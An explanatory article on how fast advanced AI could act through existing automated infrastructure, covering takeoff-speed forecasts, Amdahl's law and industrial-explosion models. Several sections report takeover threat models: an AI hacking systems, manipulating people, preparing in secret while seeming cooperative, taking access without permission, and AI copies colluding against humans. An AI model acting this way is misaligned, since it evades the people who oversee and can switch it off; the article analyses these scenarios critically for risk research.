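# How quickly advanced AI could act through existing automated infrastructure

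## What the question asks

Automated infrastructure is the machinery, payment systems and administrative processes that software runs day to day. It includes the control systems that balance a power grid, the lines that weld car bodies, the networks that move money between banks, and the programs tax offices use to calculate what people owe. Some of it only changes records, while the rest moves matter through actuators, which are devices such as valves, motors and robot arms that turn a signal into a physical effect. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, to distinguish them from office computing.

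Much automated infrastructure already runs on commands from software, so a sufficiently capable AI could in principle supply better commands without waiting for new equipment. Whether that would bring rapid progress on large problems is disputed. Physical work takes time, owners and officials may withhold permission, and people still do some steps by hand.

### Capability and impact

Forecasts about AI often conflate how fast AI gets better at thinking with how fast its decisions change the world. The *Takeoff speeds report*, a 2023 working document by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the two. It defines capabilities takeoff speed as the rate at which AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is the rate at which their effect on the world grows from significant (for the economy, about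 $5 trillion a year of added output) to a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

AI can improve quickly and still produce slow change if regulation and safety worries keep capable systems out of use and give way only over decades. Change can also come faster than the improvement did if delays in adoption shrink as AI gets better.

In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The latter is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Davidson guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 per cent to more than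 95 per cent of economic tasks, provided the AI was aligned, meaning that its aims match those of the people it works for.

A task counts as "readily" automatable if reorganising the work around AI would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year once it made this a priority. The three-year figure therefore measures only what AI could do for willing users. Open Philanthropy says one limitation of the underlying model is that it omits the lag between developing AI and deploying it. The ten-year figure is Davidson's own tentative judgement. It is based on the decades that computers and the internet took to show up in growth figures, resistance from workers and organisations facing replacement, and a general reluctance to hand over decisions even to AI with a good safety record. Davidson also says the gap might close abruptly if AI companies kept their best systems for their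 own research, then released superhuman ones all at once.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also contains a figure relevant to what AI could do with existing equipment. In Davidson's growth model, if cognitive labour grows without limit while physical capital and technology stay fixed, output rises about fourfold and then stops rising until someone adds capital or improves the technology. This ceiling follows from assumptions about how far thinking can replace physical inputs, so it isn't a measurement. A fourfold increase is small given unlimited cognitive labour, but it would still be a very large gain from machines that already exist.

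Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar distinction in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described one fast exponential for capability and another, downstream of it, for diffusion, the spread of a working technology into use. Amodei expects AI to diffuse much faster than any earlier technology, but it still has to get through legal review, security checks and permission changes in old software. Patel suspected that people blame diffusion for things the models cannot do yet. Patel argued that an AI should be easier to take on than the humans firms hire all the time, since it can read a company's whole message archive in minutes and an employer can hire any number of copies of a model it has already vetted. This objection is strong for desk jobs but much weaker where most of the delay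 comes after the desk work is done.

### Five steps in any action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that a system can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A slightly different division is more useful for studying speed: sensing, deciding, authorising, acting and checking. Authorising is a separate step because a decision can be ready long before anyone permits it. Checking is also separate because much consequential work does not count as finished until someone has confirmed the result.

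An instant bank transfer in the United States shows how much software can do once a person has made a decision. A customer decides to pay and approves the payment on a phone. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describe what follows on FedNow, the central bank's instant-payment network. The sender's bank transmits a message. FedNow checks the message's digital signature, confirms that it is not a duplicate, compares the amount with the permitted limit, and runs a dozen or so other tests. The receiving bank replies that it accepts or rejects the payment. If it accepts, FedNow records a debit for the sender's bank and a credit for the receiving bank, which makes the payment final, and sends both banks a confirmation within seconds. The receiving bank has a few seconds more to release the money. European Union law is stricter about the total time, requiring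 that systems be able to credit the payee within 10 seconds of initiation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

After the customer's tap, software does the sensing, acting and checking, and most of the authorising, by applying limits and fraud rules that people wrote beforehand. This is close to end-to-end automation, in which a process runs from request to result with no human step, but it falls short in doubtful cases. A receiving bank that has doubts about a payment can accept it without posting it to the customer's account, and then has until midnight, Eastern time, on the next working day to investigate. In Europe a person may have to step in earlier. The European Central Bank's page *Instant Payments Regulation* describes a compulsory service that compares the payee's name with the account number before the money leaves. If the result is "close match", the payer has to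 decide whether to go ahead.

Suppose a road bridge has a cracked girder. Some bridges have strain sensors, but often an inspector finds the crack in person. Engineers already model the loads and draft the repair on computers, and a capable AI might do that part in minutes. Officials then have to approve a budget, a contract and a road closure, although the forms are electronic. A crew has to bring in a crane, fit steel rolled at a mill, and perhaps pour concrete, whose strength engineers commonly specify at 28 days after pouring. Another inspection follows before traffic returns.

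The transfer is so much quicker because its result is itself a record. Once FedNow has changed two balances, the customer has the result they wanted, and no actuator has to move anything.

Even where every step is digital, an AI agent may finish its part in seconds and then wait much longer for a person's permission. Such an agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to have an agent stop and ask a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible (such as making a purchase), or when the cost exceeds a set spending limit. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. Their scale of autonomy runs from "assist", where the agent only proposes actions, to "autopilot",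 where it acts without confirmation. The agents may freely read logs and edit files inside a user's project, but they always need the user's approval to submit a computation, and the developers have put no class of action on autopilot.

### How much faster a process becomes

Lead time is the time from a decision to its result in the world, and it varies widely within a single industry. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the AI company xAI completed its Colossus computing cluster in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical.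 Meta's much larger Hyperion cluster has a lead time of four to five years.

How far AI can shorten a lead time depends on how much of it AI can touch. Suppose a share *p* of the lead time becomes faster by a factor *s*, and the rest stays as it was. A process that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

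This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

If AI makes the desk work in a ten-week process instant, the speedup depends on how many of those weeks are desk work. If nine are, one week remains and the process is 10 times faster, whereas if only one is, nine weeks remain and the same AI makes the process 1.11 times faster.

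| Share of lead time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

In the upper rows, a tenfold improvement already achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Better AI makes much further difference only when desk work takes up most of the lead time.

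*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to commercial aviation. If AI can address perhaps 30 per cent of what holds the industry back, even perfect AI brings a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators, and airlines would still have to retrain pilots and replace fleets. The 30 per cent is a guess, and Duraisamy concedes that the analysis is simplistic. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the same calculation to programming. Writing code is only about 20 per cent of a developer's job, so automating it perfectly would save about a fifth of the time, a speed-up of about 1.25 times.

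The programming example also shows a weakness in this kind of reasoning, which is that *p* changes over time. Amodei described to Patel a progression from models that write 90 per cent of the lines of code to models that do 90 per cent of the whole job, including testing and writing memos. Each step increases the share of the work that AI can speed up, so an estimate of *p* from a year or two ago may already be too low.

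The way a process works can also change. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, discusses a robot factory. No number of extra engineers will double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. But with an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and with better robots they might one day rebuild the whole factory far more quickly. Trammell treats the limit as a result of today's tools that later tools could raise.

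The formula covers how long one job takes but not how many jobs can run at once. An AI that planned a thousand bridge repairs in a day would speed up the work very little if the region had crews for only fifty at a time.

### Access given and access taken

The examples so far assume that somebody connected the AI to the system on purpose. The owner gives the AI an account, a list of permitted commands and perhaps a spending limit, and can withdraw any of these permissions. An AI could also take access by acting through systems whose owners never agreed to it, or by going beyond what they allowed.

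The difference is mainly in the authorising step. When owners give access, authorising takes as long as they and their regulators choose. Better AI might shorten even this step. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson imagines a superhuman, aligned AI persuading regulators, in good faith, to let it work more widely on curing diseases. An AI that takes access skips the step. For this reason, Davidson expects AI's impact to grow faster than its capability if AGI is not aligned. Human decisions about deployment would limit its effects until AI systems found they could override those decisions, and the effects could then grow very suddenly.

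Taking access without permission, however, would not speed up physical processes such as the hardening of concrete. It would also set the AI against the people who run the equipment, many of whom can disconnect a controller or work a valve by hand. The time an AI saved by ignoring permission would depend on how much of the delay came from waiting for it.

As of December 2026, AI is much further along in deciding than in acting. The leading models work as agents, alone or in coordinated teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They are strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. In February, Amodei told Patel that the little doubt that remained was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission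 to Mars. These models are not yet AGI, and AGI itself would leave physical work undone. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts looking, listening and choosing the next movement as the cognitive part of a plumber's job, but a person or machine still has to turn the wrench.

People who expect AI to go well beyond its present abilities disagree about how quickly it could then change the world. Some think it could act within days or months, because software already directs enough of the world's machinery, money and administration. Others think it would first have to build robots and factories, which it could do within a few years. A third group thinks change would take years or decades however good the AI became, because it would have to wait for the steps people still do.

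## The view that AI could act within days or months through systems that already exist

People who hold this view point out that one person with a computer can already hire staff, move money, order goods from a factory, commission laboratory work and control machines on a network. They argue that an AI that was much better at these tasks than any person, or that ran in millions of copies, could do them on a far larger scale.

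Most of the writing is about AI that acts against its owners' wishes, because the writers wanted to know how dangerous AI could be. Their arguments about what a program can reach from inside a computer apply equally to AI that companies and governments deliberately use.

### From new machines to existing ones

An early version of this view appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that persuasion and strategy come from the brain, as academic ability does, so a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be good at them too. The paper is partly a reply to people who equate intelligence with academic ability and therefore expect a clever machine to lose to anyone with money or a gun. Yudkowsky points out that humans invented both money and guns, and writes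 that people who say intelligence is no match for money talk "as if mice used money".

In this chapter, though, the AI needs existing systems only at the start. Yudkowsky expects a very fast AI to look for "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at closer to its own speed of thought. The example is molecular nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that could assemble more of themselves. Commercial laboratories and couriers would supply the first parts, a stage that Yudkowsky guessed might take about a week. For an AI thinking a million times faster than a person, that week would amount to some 19,000 years of thought. The chapter presents the scenario as imaginary and does not show that such machines would work.

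Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes more specifically how an AI would extend its reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Hacking would give the AI computers, money and infrastructure, and manipulation would give it human help. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI might reach that level in stages, by using a strong ability in AI research to build the social skills it lacked. It would then prepare in secret while seeming cooperative, and act openly only when its plan was ready.

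The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity set humans apart, and Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A member of the reading group added that the enormous growth in human abilities over the past 20,000 years was caused by accumulated knowledge and tools, not by a change in intelligence. That objection has less force against an AI that arrives today, because the AI could use this knowledge, much of it already in a form it could read, along with existing factories and banks.

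Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that a less capable AI would be enough. The AI he describes can do only what a person working remotely can do, which makes it roughly AGI, and its advantage is the number of copies. Karnofsky expects people to create most of these copies, because doing so is profitable, and to connect them to companies, robots and perhaps weapons. The danger comes if the AIs turn out to have aims that conflict with human ones and work together to pursue them.

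Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI could work through people it paid, deceived or asked for help. It could also use robots that it had taken over or that companies had put under its control. They also keep the older idea of molecular machines, which *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, describes as a field that smarter-than-human AI may explore. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, is willing to make his case without exotic nanotechnology. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a great deal of money and get into nearly all the world's computer systems in days or weeks rather than months, and could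 then get people around the world to work for it.

All these authors describe AI that acts, at least eventually, without its owners' consent. *The real AI deploys itself* (2026) mainly concerns ordinary commercial use. AI companies would remove the obstacles to adoption by employing their own systems as consultants, salespeople and lobbyists. The post describes deployment as potentially "lightning-quick" but gives no figure in days or months.

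### The premises

Much valuable work is already done on computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses this point in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, to answer people who expect slow progress in robotics to delay everything. Aschenbrenner argues that AI does not have to automate everything, only AI research, and that researchers at the leading laboratories do jobs that need no body. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that an AI with internet access could do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. However, the argument about AI research does not apply to all remote work, because AI research produces software, while many remote workers produce designs, orders and instructions that someone else has to carry out, as with the bridge repair.

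Software is also easy to copy, so a system able to fill one post can fill a great many. Karnofsky's estimate of how many comes from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train and run a human-level AI. Training takes far more than running. The computation that went into training would therefore be enough to run a large workforce:

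copies working for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy needs in a year

If, for illustration, training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 3 × 10²¹ a year), the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own figure is several hundred million. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned anything to pay for more computers. *The real AI deploys itself* points out that knowledge one copy gains can also go straight to the others, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately.

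These copies would run on chips that somebody owns and can switch off. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky concedes that this would hinder AI acting against people, but expects a large enough population of copies to find a way around it. For AI acting with permission, the more serious limit is physical resources, because three hundred million extra planners would be competing for the same cranes, laboratories and factory time.

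An AI with money could pay people to do physical work, either by hiring workers directly or by using contract manufacturers, which build to other firms' designs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also give some small examples of people responding to AI. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off its GPT-4o model, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. These cases show that AI can get people to attend events and to complain, but they are weak evidence that it could organise thousands of people to do skilled work for months, although human managers already do that with email and wages.

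An AI's wealth would also be useful only as long as other people honoured it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that gained a large share of the world's wealth by trading stocks. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets permanently before they let a single trader dominate them. An AI that spread its earnings across many ordinary businesses would attract less attention but would probably take longer to get rich.

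The remaining premise is that a capable newcomer could learn the systems an organisation already has, so nobody would need to rebuild them. *The real AI deploys itself* lists four things that people expect to slow AI down: it may need real-world experience, businesses have to fit it into their work, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation gets in the way. According to the post, experts can already reduce all four, but there are too few of them. AI that matched the best people would end the shortage. It could learn a job as a star recruit does, by watching colleagues and asking questions. AI companies could offer free consultants to plan the change and a free month's trial, and firms that held out would fall behind their competitors.

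This is a good answer to the complaint that old software cannot accommodate AI, since people already operate that software all day without any special connection to it. The post's argument about regulation is less convincing. Its example is Uber, which broke laws as it expanded until it had too many loyal customers for politicians to oppose it comfortably. Uber did this over years and city by city, so its history is better evidence that companies can overcome rules than that they can do so in months. An app can also start operating before regulators react, which is much harder for a new drug or a power station. Even by the post's account, mistrust and regulation could slow adoption if society gets serious about them before such AI arrives.

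Machines designed for software control would need even less adaptation than offices. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a sufficiently capable AI could do more with existing robots, though whether it could quickly build many more is a separate question.

### Defenders with the same tools

Brian Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that AI will overtake people in one narrow field after another before it overtakes them in all, and that people will by then be using the narrower systems. He therefore objects to imagining a human-level AI in a world otherwise like the present one. A program expert in military planning, for instance, could advise people on how to respond to a hostile AI. His example from existing infrastructure is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading made American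 share prices fall suddenly. An automatic circuit breaker, which pauses trading, stopped the fall before people could have understood what was happening.

Tomasik argues mainly against a sudden leap in ability. He finds it more plausible that a human-level AI could gain power by spreading copies of itself over the internet and taking control of human infrastructure. His objection therefore applies more to Yudkowsky's version than to Karnofsky's, in which AI spreads gradually and people install most of it themselves.

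Karnofsky argues that rival AIs would not keep each other in check if they had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with each other. The balance of power would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This argument assumes that AIs could trust one another. If one AI had a reliable way to verify another's intentions, human overseers could use the same method to find out which systems were hostile.

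Even if defensive AI stayed on people's side, it might be at a disadvantage. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI guarding a house. An attacker could cut off the power from somewhere else, so the guard would have to monitor and control a large part of the world outside. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust even a good AI with the powers it would need to protect them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) notes that a defensive AI has to obey laws that an attacker can ignore. The defence also has to hold in every field, because one decisive defeat, in cybersecurity for example, could undo its success in the rest.

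Defenders have advantages too, since they own the equipment and can disconnect it, and an attacker that fails once may not get a second attempt. But defensive AI helps them only if they install it in time. If AI companies kept their best models to themselves for a while, as Davidson thought possible, everyone else would be defending with weaker ones. Existing defences also have gaps, as Anthropic disclosed in 2026 after its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed and what would happen before the first superhuman system. The arguments about attack and defence do not settle these questions either, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

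If AI spreads gradually, as Tomasik describes, a new AI system acting with permission would have less to achieve in its first weeks, because earlier systems would already have made the easiest improvements. But those systems would also have left in place the accounts, permissions and data connections that the new one needs.

### How much trial and error new technology needs

*Contra EY*, a June 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky. It grants that AGI might out-think all of humanity, but argues that it would still need physical experiments to develop anything new, and that for a long time humans would have to carry them out.

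The post distinguishes improving a familiar technology from creating a new one. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but engineers by then had four decades of aeroplanes to learn from. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful prototype, and the post puts the first mass-produced aeroplane 23 years later. Moderna manufactured the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass manufacture. Based on such cases, the post predicts that AGI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

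It also quotes a commenter on why an AI could not just take over a factory and have it make something else. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products and needs physical adjustment to make others. It also depends on people to bring in raw materials, move unfinished goods between lines, and test or assemble the results. Complex products take time even when everything works. A computer chip, for example, takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product with the machinery already in place. An AI that bought the factory's time honestly, by outbidding other customers, would still have to wait for retooling and production.

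The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because, as one reply to the post observes, the gap between a first prototype and mass production includes years when nobody was working hard on the problem or when engineers lacked the right materials. Some of the dates are also doubtful, since factories built thousands of aircraft during the First World War. Another commenter agreed that AI could not build machinery by magic, but doubted that humanity would survive more than a year after the release of AGI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants. The commenter promised a detailed argument but did not give it in the discussion.

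A third reply is that secrecy might greatly slow an AI's experiments, whereas with human cooperation it could probably do research much faster than people do. An AI acting without permission might lose the time it saved on approvals because it cannot openly book laboratories, recruit specialists or publish a request for data.

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for results can become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies, but reply that better thinking can also shorten the wait. A good enough reasoner may find that old data already contains the answer, or may test an idea in simulation. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine their results. It might also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers already do some of this with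 space probes, putting great effort into getting the design right before launch because failure is so expensive.

Their main historical case is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This late acceleration is evidence that people can address a bottleneck once they have found it. But the project still took 13 years, so it only modestly supports a forecast of months.

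Simulation has improved since *Contra EY* appeared. The post cites the limits of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which could not model the other molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3 has been able to model these molecules since 2024. Prediction can therefore replace more experiments than the post suggests, though laboratories still have to test whether a new protein does what its designer intended.

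The 30-year estimate is also for how long it would take before AI could do without people, not how long AI would need in order to act. An AI could operate existing machinery before then, as long as people kept the power stations and supply chains running. If the AI had permission to act, people would do this anyway, because the economy is their own. A hostile AI would have more difficulty, since a disruption large enough to defeat people could also cut off its electricity and spare parts. It might do a great deal in its first weeks but still depend on human labour for years.

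### What has to be true

For AI to get large results within days or months from what already exists, several conditions have to hold together:

- Most of the delay must come from work that AI can do at a computer. Where physical work is also necessary, the people and machines that do it must have spare capacity.
- Enough chips must already exist to run the copies, and the AI must have the use of them.
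- The AI must learn unfamiliar software and organisations at least as fast as a very good new employee.
- Banks, suppliers and workers must accept its payments and orders, and go on accepting them once the scale of its activity is obvious.
- The plan must use technology that already works, or need so few experiments that they fit into the time.
- If the AI has permission, its owners and regulators must approve its actions at the same pace. If it does not, it must get past defenders who have AI of their own and can unplug the equipment.

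## The view that AI would first build robots and factories, and could do so in a few years

A second group of forecasters expects spare capacity to be the first condition to fail. They accept that AI could get a good deal out of the world's existing machines, money and workers, but they think those gains would run out. To go further, AI would have to build more robots and factories, and they expect this to happen quickly because robots can help build more robots. They call the result an industrial explosion, meaning very fast physical growth in which machines build more machines without human labour.

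### Where better thinking stops paying

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world in which everybody already has a hundred PhD-level AIs checking their smallest decisions. One more AI chip would then earn less than it cost to make, so investors would put their money into robots instead.

Growth could then be fast, according to the same article, because firms could manufacture robots to do the work. A firm that doubles its factories today still has to find people to work in them. If robots can do the work, the firm can use its output to add workers as well as buildings and machines, and doubling all three roughly doubles production. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate, whereas automating research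 alone might not. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would push growth to 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double in about 2.6 years, compared with about twenty at present.

### Forethought's three stages

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) divides the process into three stages. (Davidson also wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*.) In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers would carry phones or wear cameras, and AI would watch what they did and tell them how to do it better. It would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. This stage needs hardly any new machinery, so it is the closest of the three to the view that AI could act through existing infrastructure.

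Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years, from three sources:

- Workers would become about twice as productive. In a selection of mostly manual jobs, the very best people produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Organisations would become about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over average ones.
- The manual workforce would about double, as people whose desk jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

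Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. This treats the three gains as separate, but they overlap. A top firm does well partly because it hires good workers and owns good equipment, and AI advice doesn't supply the equipment. Forethought partly allows for this by using a less extreme group of firms than of workers. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output if they had to share the same machines. In Davidson's earlier model, unlimited thinking with fixed capital raised output fourfold. Even with some extra output from the new manual workers, a tenfold rise looks like the top of the range.

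In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and build more of themselves. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One method compares the value of what factories produce each year with the value of the factories themselves. A factory worth $1 billion that turns out $1 billion of equipment a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests about two years. The post, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions; the error does not change the ratio. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder of Coefficient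 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the Bureau's data and puts all privately owned equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing could not plausibly own only a five-thousandth of that.

Forethought then shortens the doubling time from two years to one or less, because robots could work day and night and AI management might make factories two to four times as productive. The productivity estimate is based on the same figures for workers and firms as the tenfold gain, so if those figures are too generous, the doubling time is too short.

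The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this estimate to between one and two years, because doubling the number of robots would require new factories as well as rented space in old ones, and hurried construction costs more. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

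Forethought rightly gives this second method less weight. A similar calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with cheaper robots and a higher wage, gives six weeks. Both calculations also value the robot's work at today's wages, which would hardly last once millions of robots were competing for the same jobs.

The post gives a doubling time of about a year in one place and a few years in another. Both figures assume that all output goes into further growth. In a reply below the post, one commenter accepts that each doubling would take five times as long if people kept consuming four fifths of output, as they do now. Experience, however, would speed up growth. Based on past cost declines in other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after one to five doublings of the robot stock.

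The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, though organisms that copy themselves this fast cannot build industrial facilities such as steel mills. The forecast of a few years does not depend on this stage.

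### A machine economy in miniature

Binder's calculation includes the mines, smelters and power stations that supply factories, since a factory's output is little guide to whether these suppliers can keep up. It uses input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

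The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it consumes nothing. Every product has to satisfy a balance:

yearly output = amount other industries use up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which this balance can hold for all products at once. An economy can grow at this rate only with a particular mix of industries, because too many steel mills for its machine shops would waste steel, and too few would leave machine shops idle.

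Suppose an economy has only machines and steel. In a year, a machine can make either one new machine, using one unit of steel, or two units of steel. Ten per cent of machines wear out every year. Starting with 900 machines, the result depends on how the owner divides them:

| Machines assigned to making machines | Machines assigned to making steel | Steel produced | New machines | Growth after 90 wear out |
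|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 900 | 450 | 40% |
| 600 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 57% |
| 720 | 180 | 360 | 360 | 30% |

The best division assigns two thirds of the machines to making more machines. There are 1,410 machines after a year, and the stock doubles in about 1.5 years. If people take half the new machines for their own use, only 300 join the stock while 90 still wear out. Growth falls to 23 per cent and doubling takes 3.3 years. The doubling time more than doubles because half as many machines are added but the same number wear out.

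### How fast Binder thinks a robot economy could grow

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does this for the United States, using tables for 2017 that cover 402 industries. Binder assumes that robots and computer chips replace all the workers and that every industry otherwise produces as it did in 2017.

| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | About 1 year |
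| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Robots and chips are a small part of everything the economy has to build, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. Ore also has little effect on growth, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, so Binder also works out the electric case.

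The doubling refers to physical output, mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings. Restaurants and hospitals play almost no part in an economy growing this fast. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so much, and another answered that rival countries could always want more weapons. Binder answers that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold before everyone on Earth could live as well as a rich American does.

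The annual doubling also depends on how intensively the equipment is used. With modest allowances for construction delays and for costlier mining and energy, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they run continuously. These become 2.2 and 1.2 years when consumption is set using a standard economic model. Rates for other rich countries are close to the American one, so the result is not specific to American data.

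Binder considers all this cautious because the methods of 2017 suit human workers. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the rate rises when factories drop equipment and services that only people need, when average plants catch up with the best, and when builders put up cheaper structures that wear out sooner.

The argument is weaker on chips. One reader thought that doubling chip production every year could be very hard, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but acknowledged not having studied the matter in detail and said a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. Even with a small share of capital, chips could still limit robot production, because every robot needs one and there is no substitute. A new chip factory takes years to build, according to Forethought's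 estimates.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can double every year only once it has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and far too few machine tools. Binder therefore built a second model of the transition to that mix, starting on the day AI and robots can do all the work.

A simplified version shows why the starting investment matters less than one might expect. Investors put a share *s* of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If producing one unit of output a year takes *v* units of capital, the automated sector matches the whole existing economy after

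years to first doubling = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

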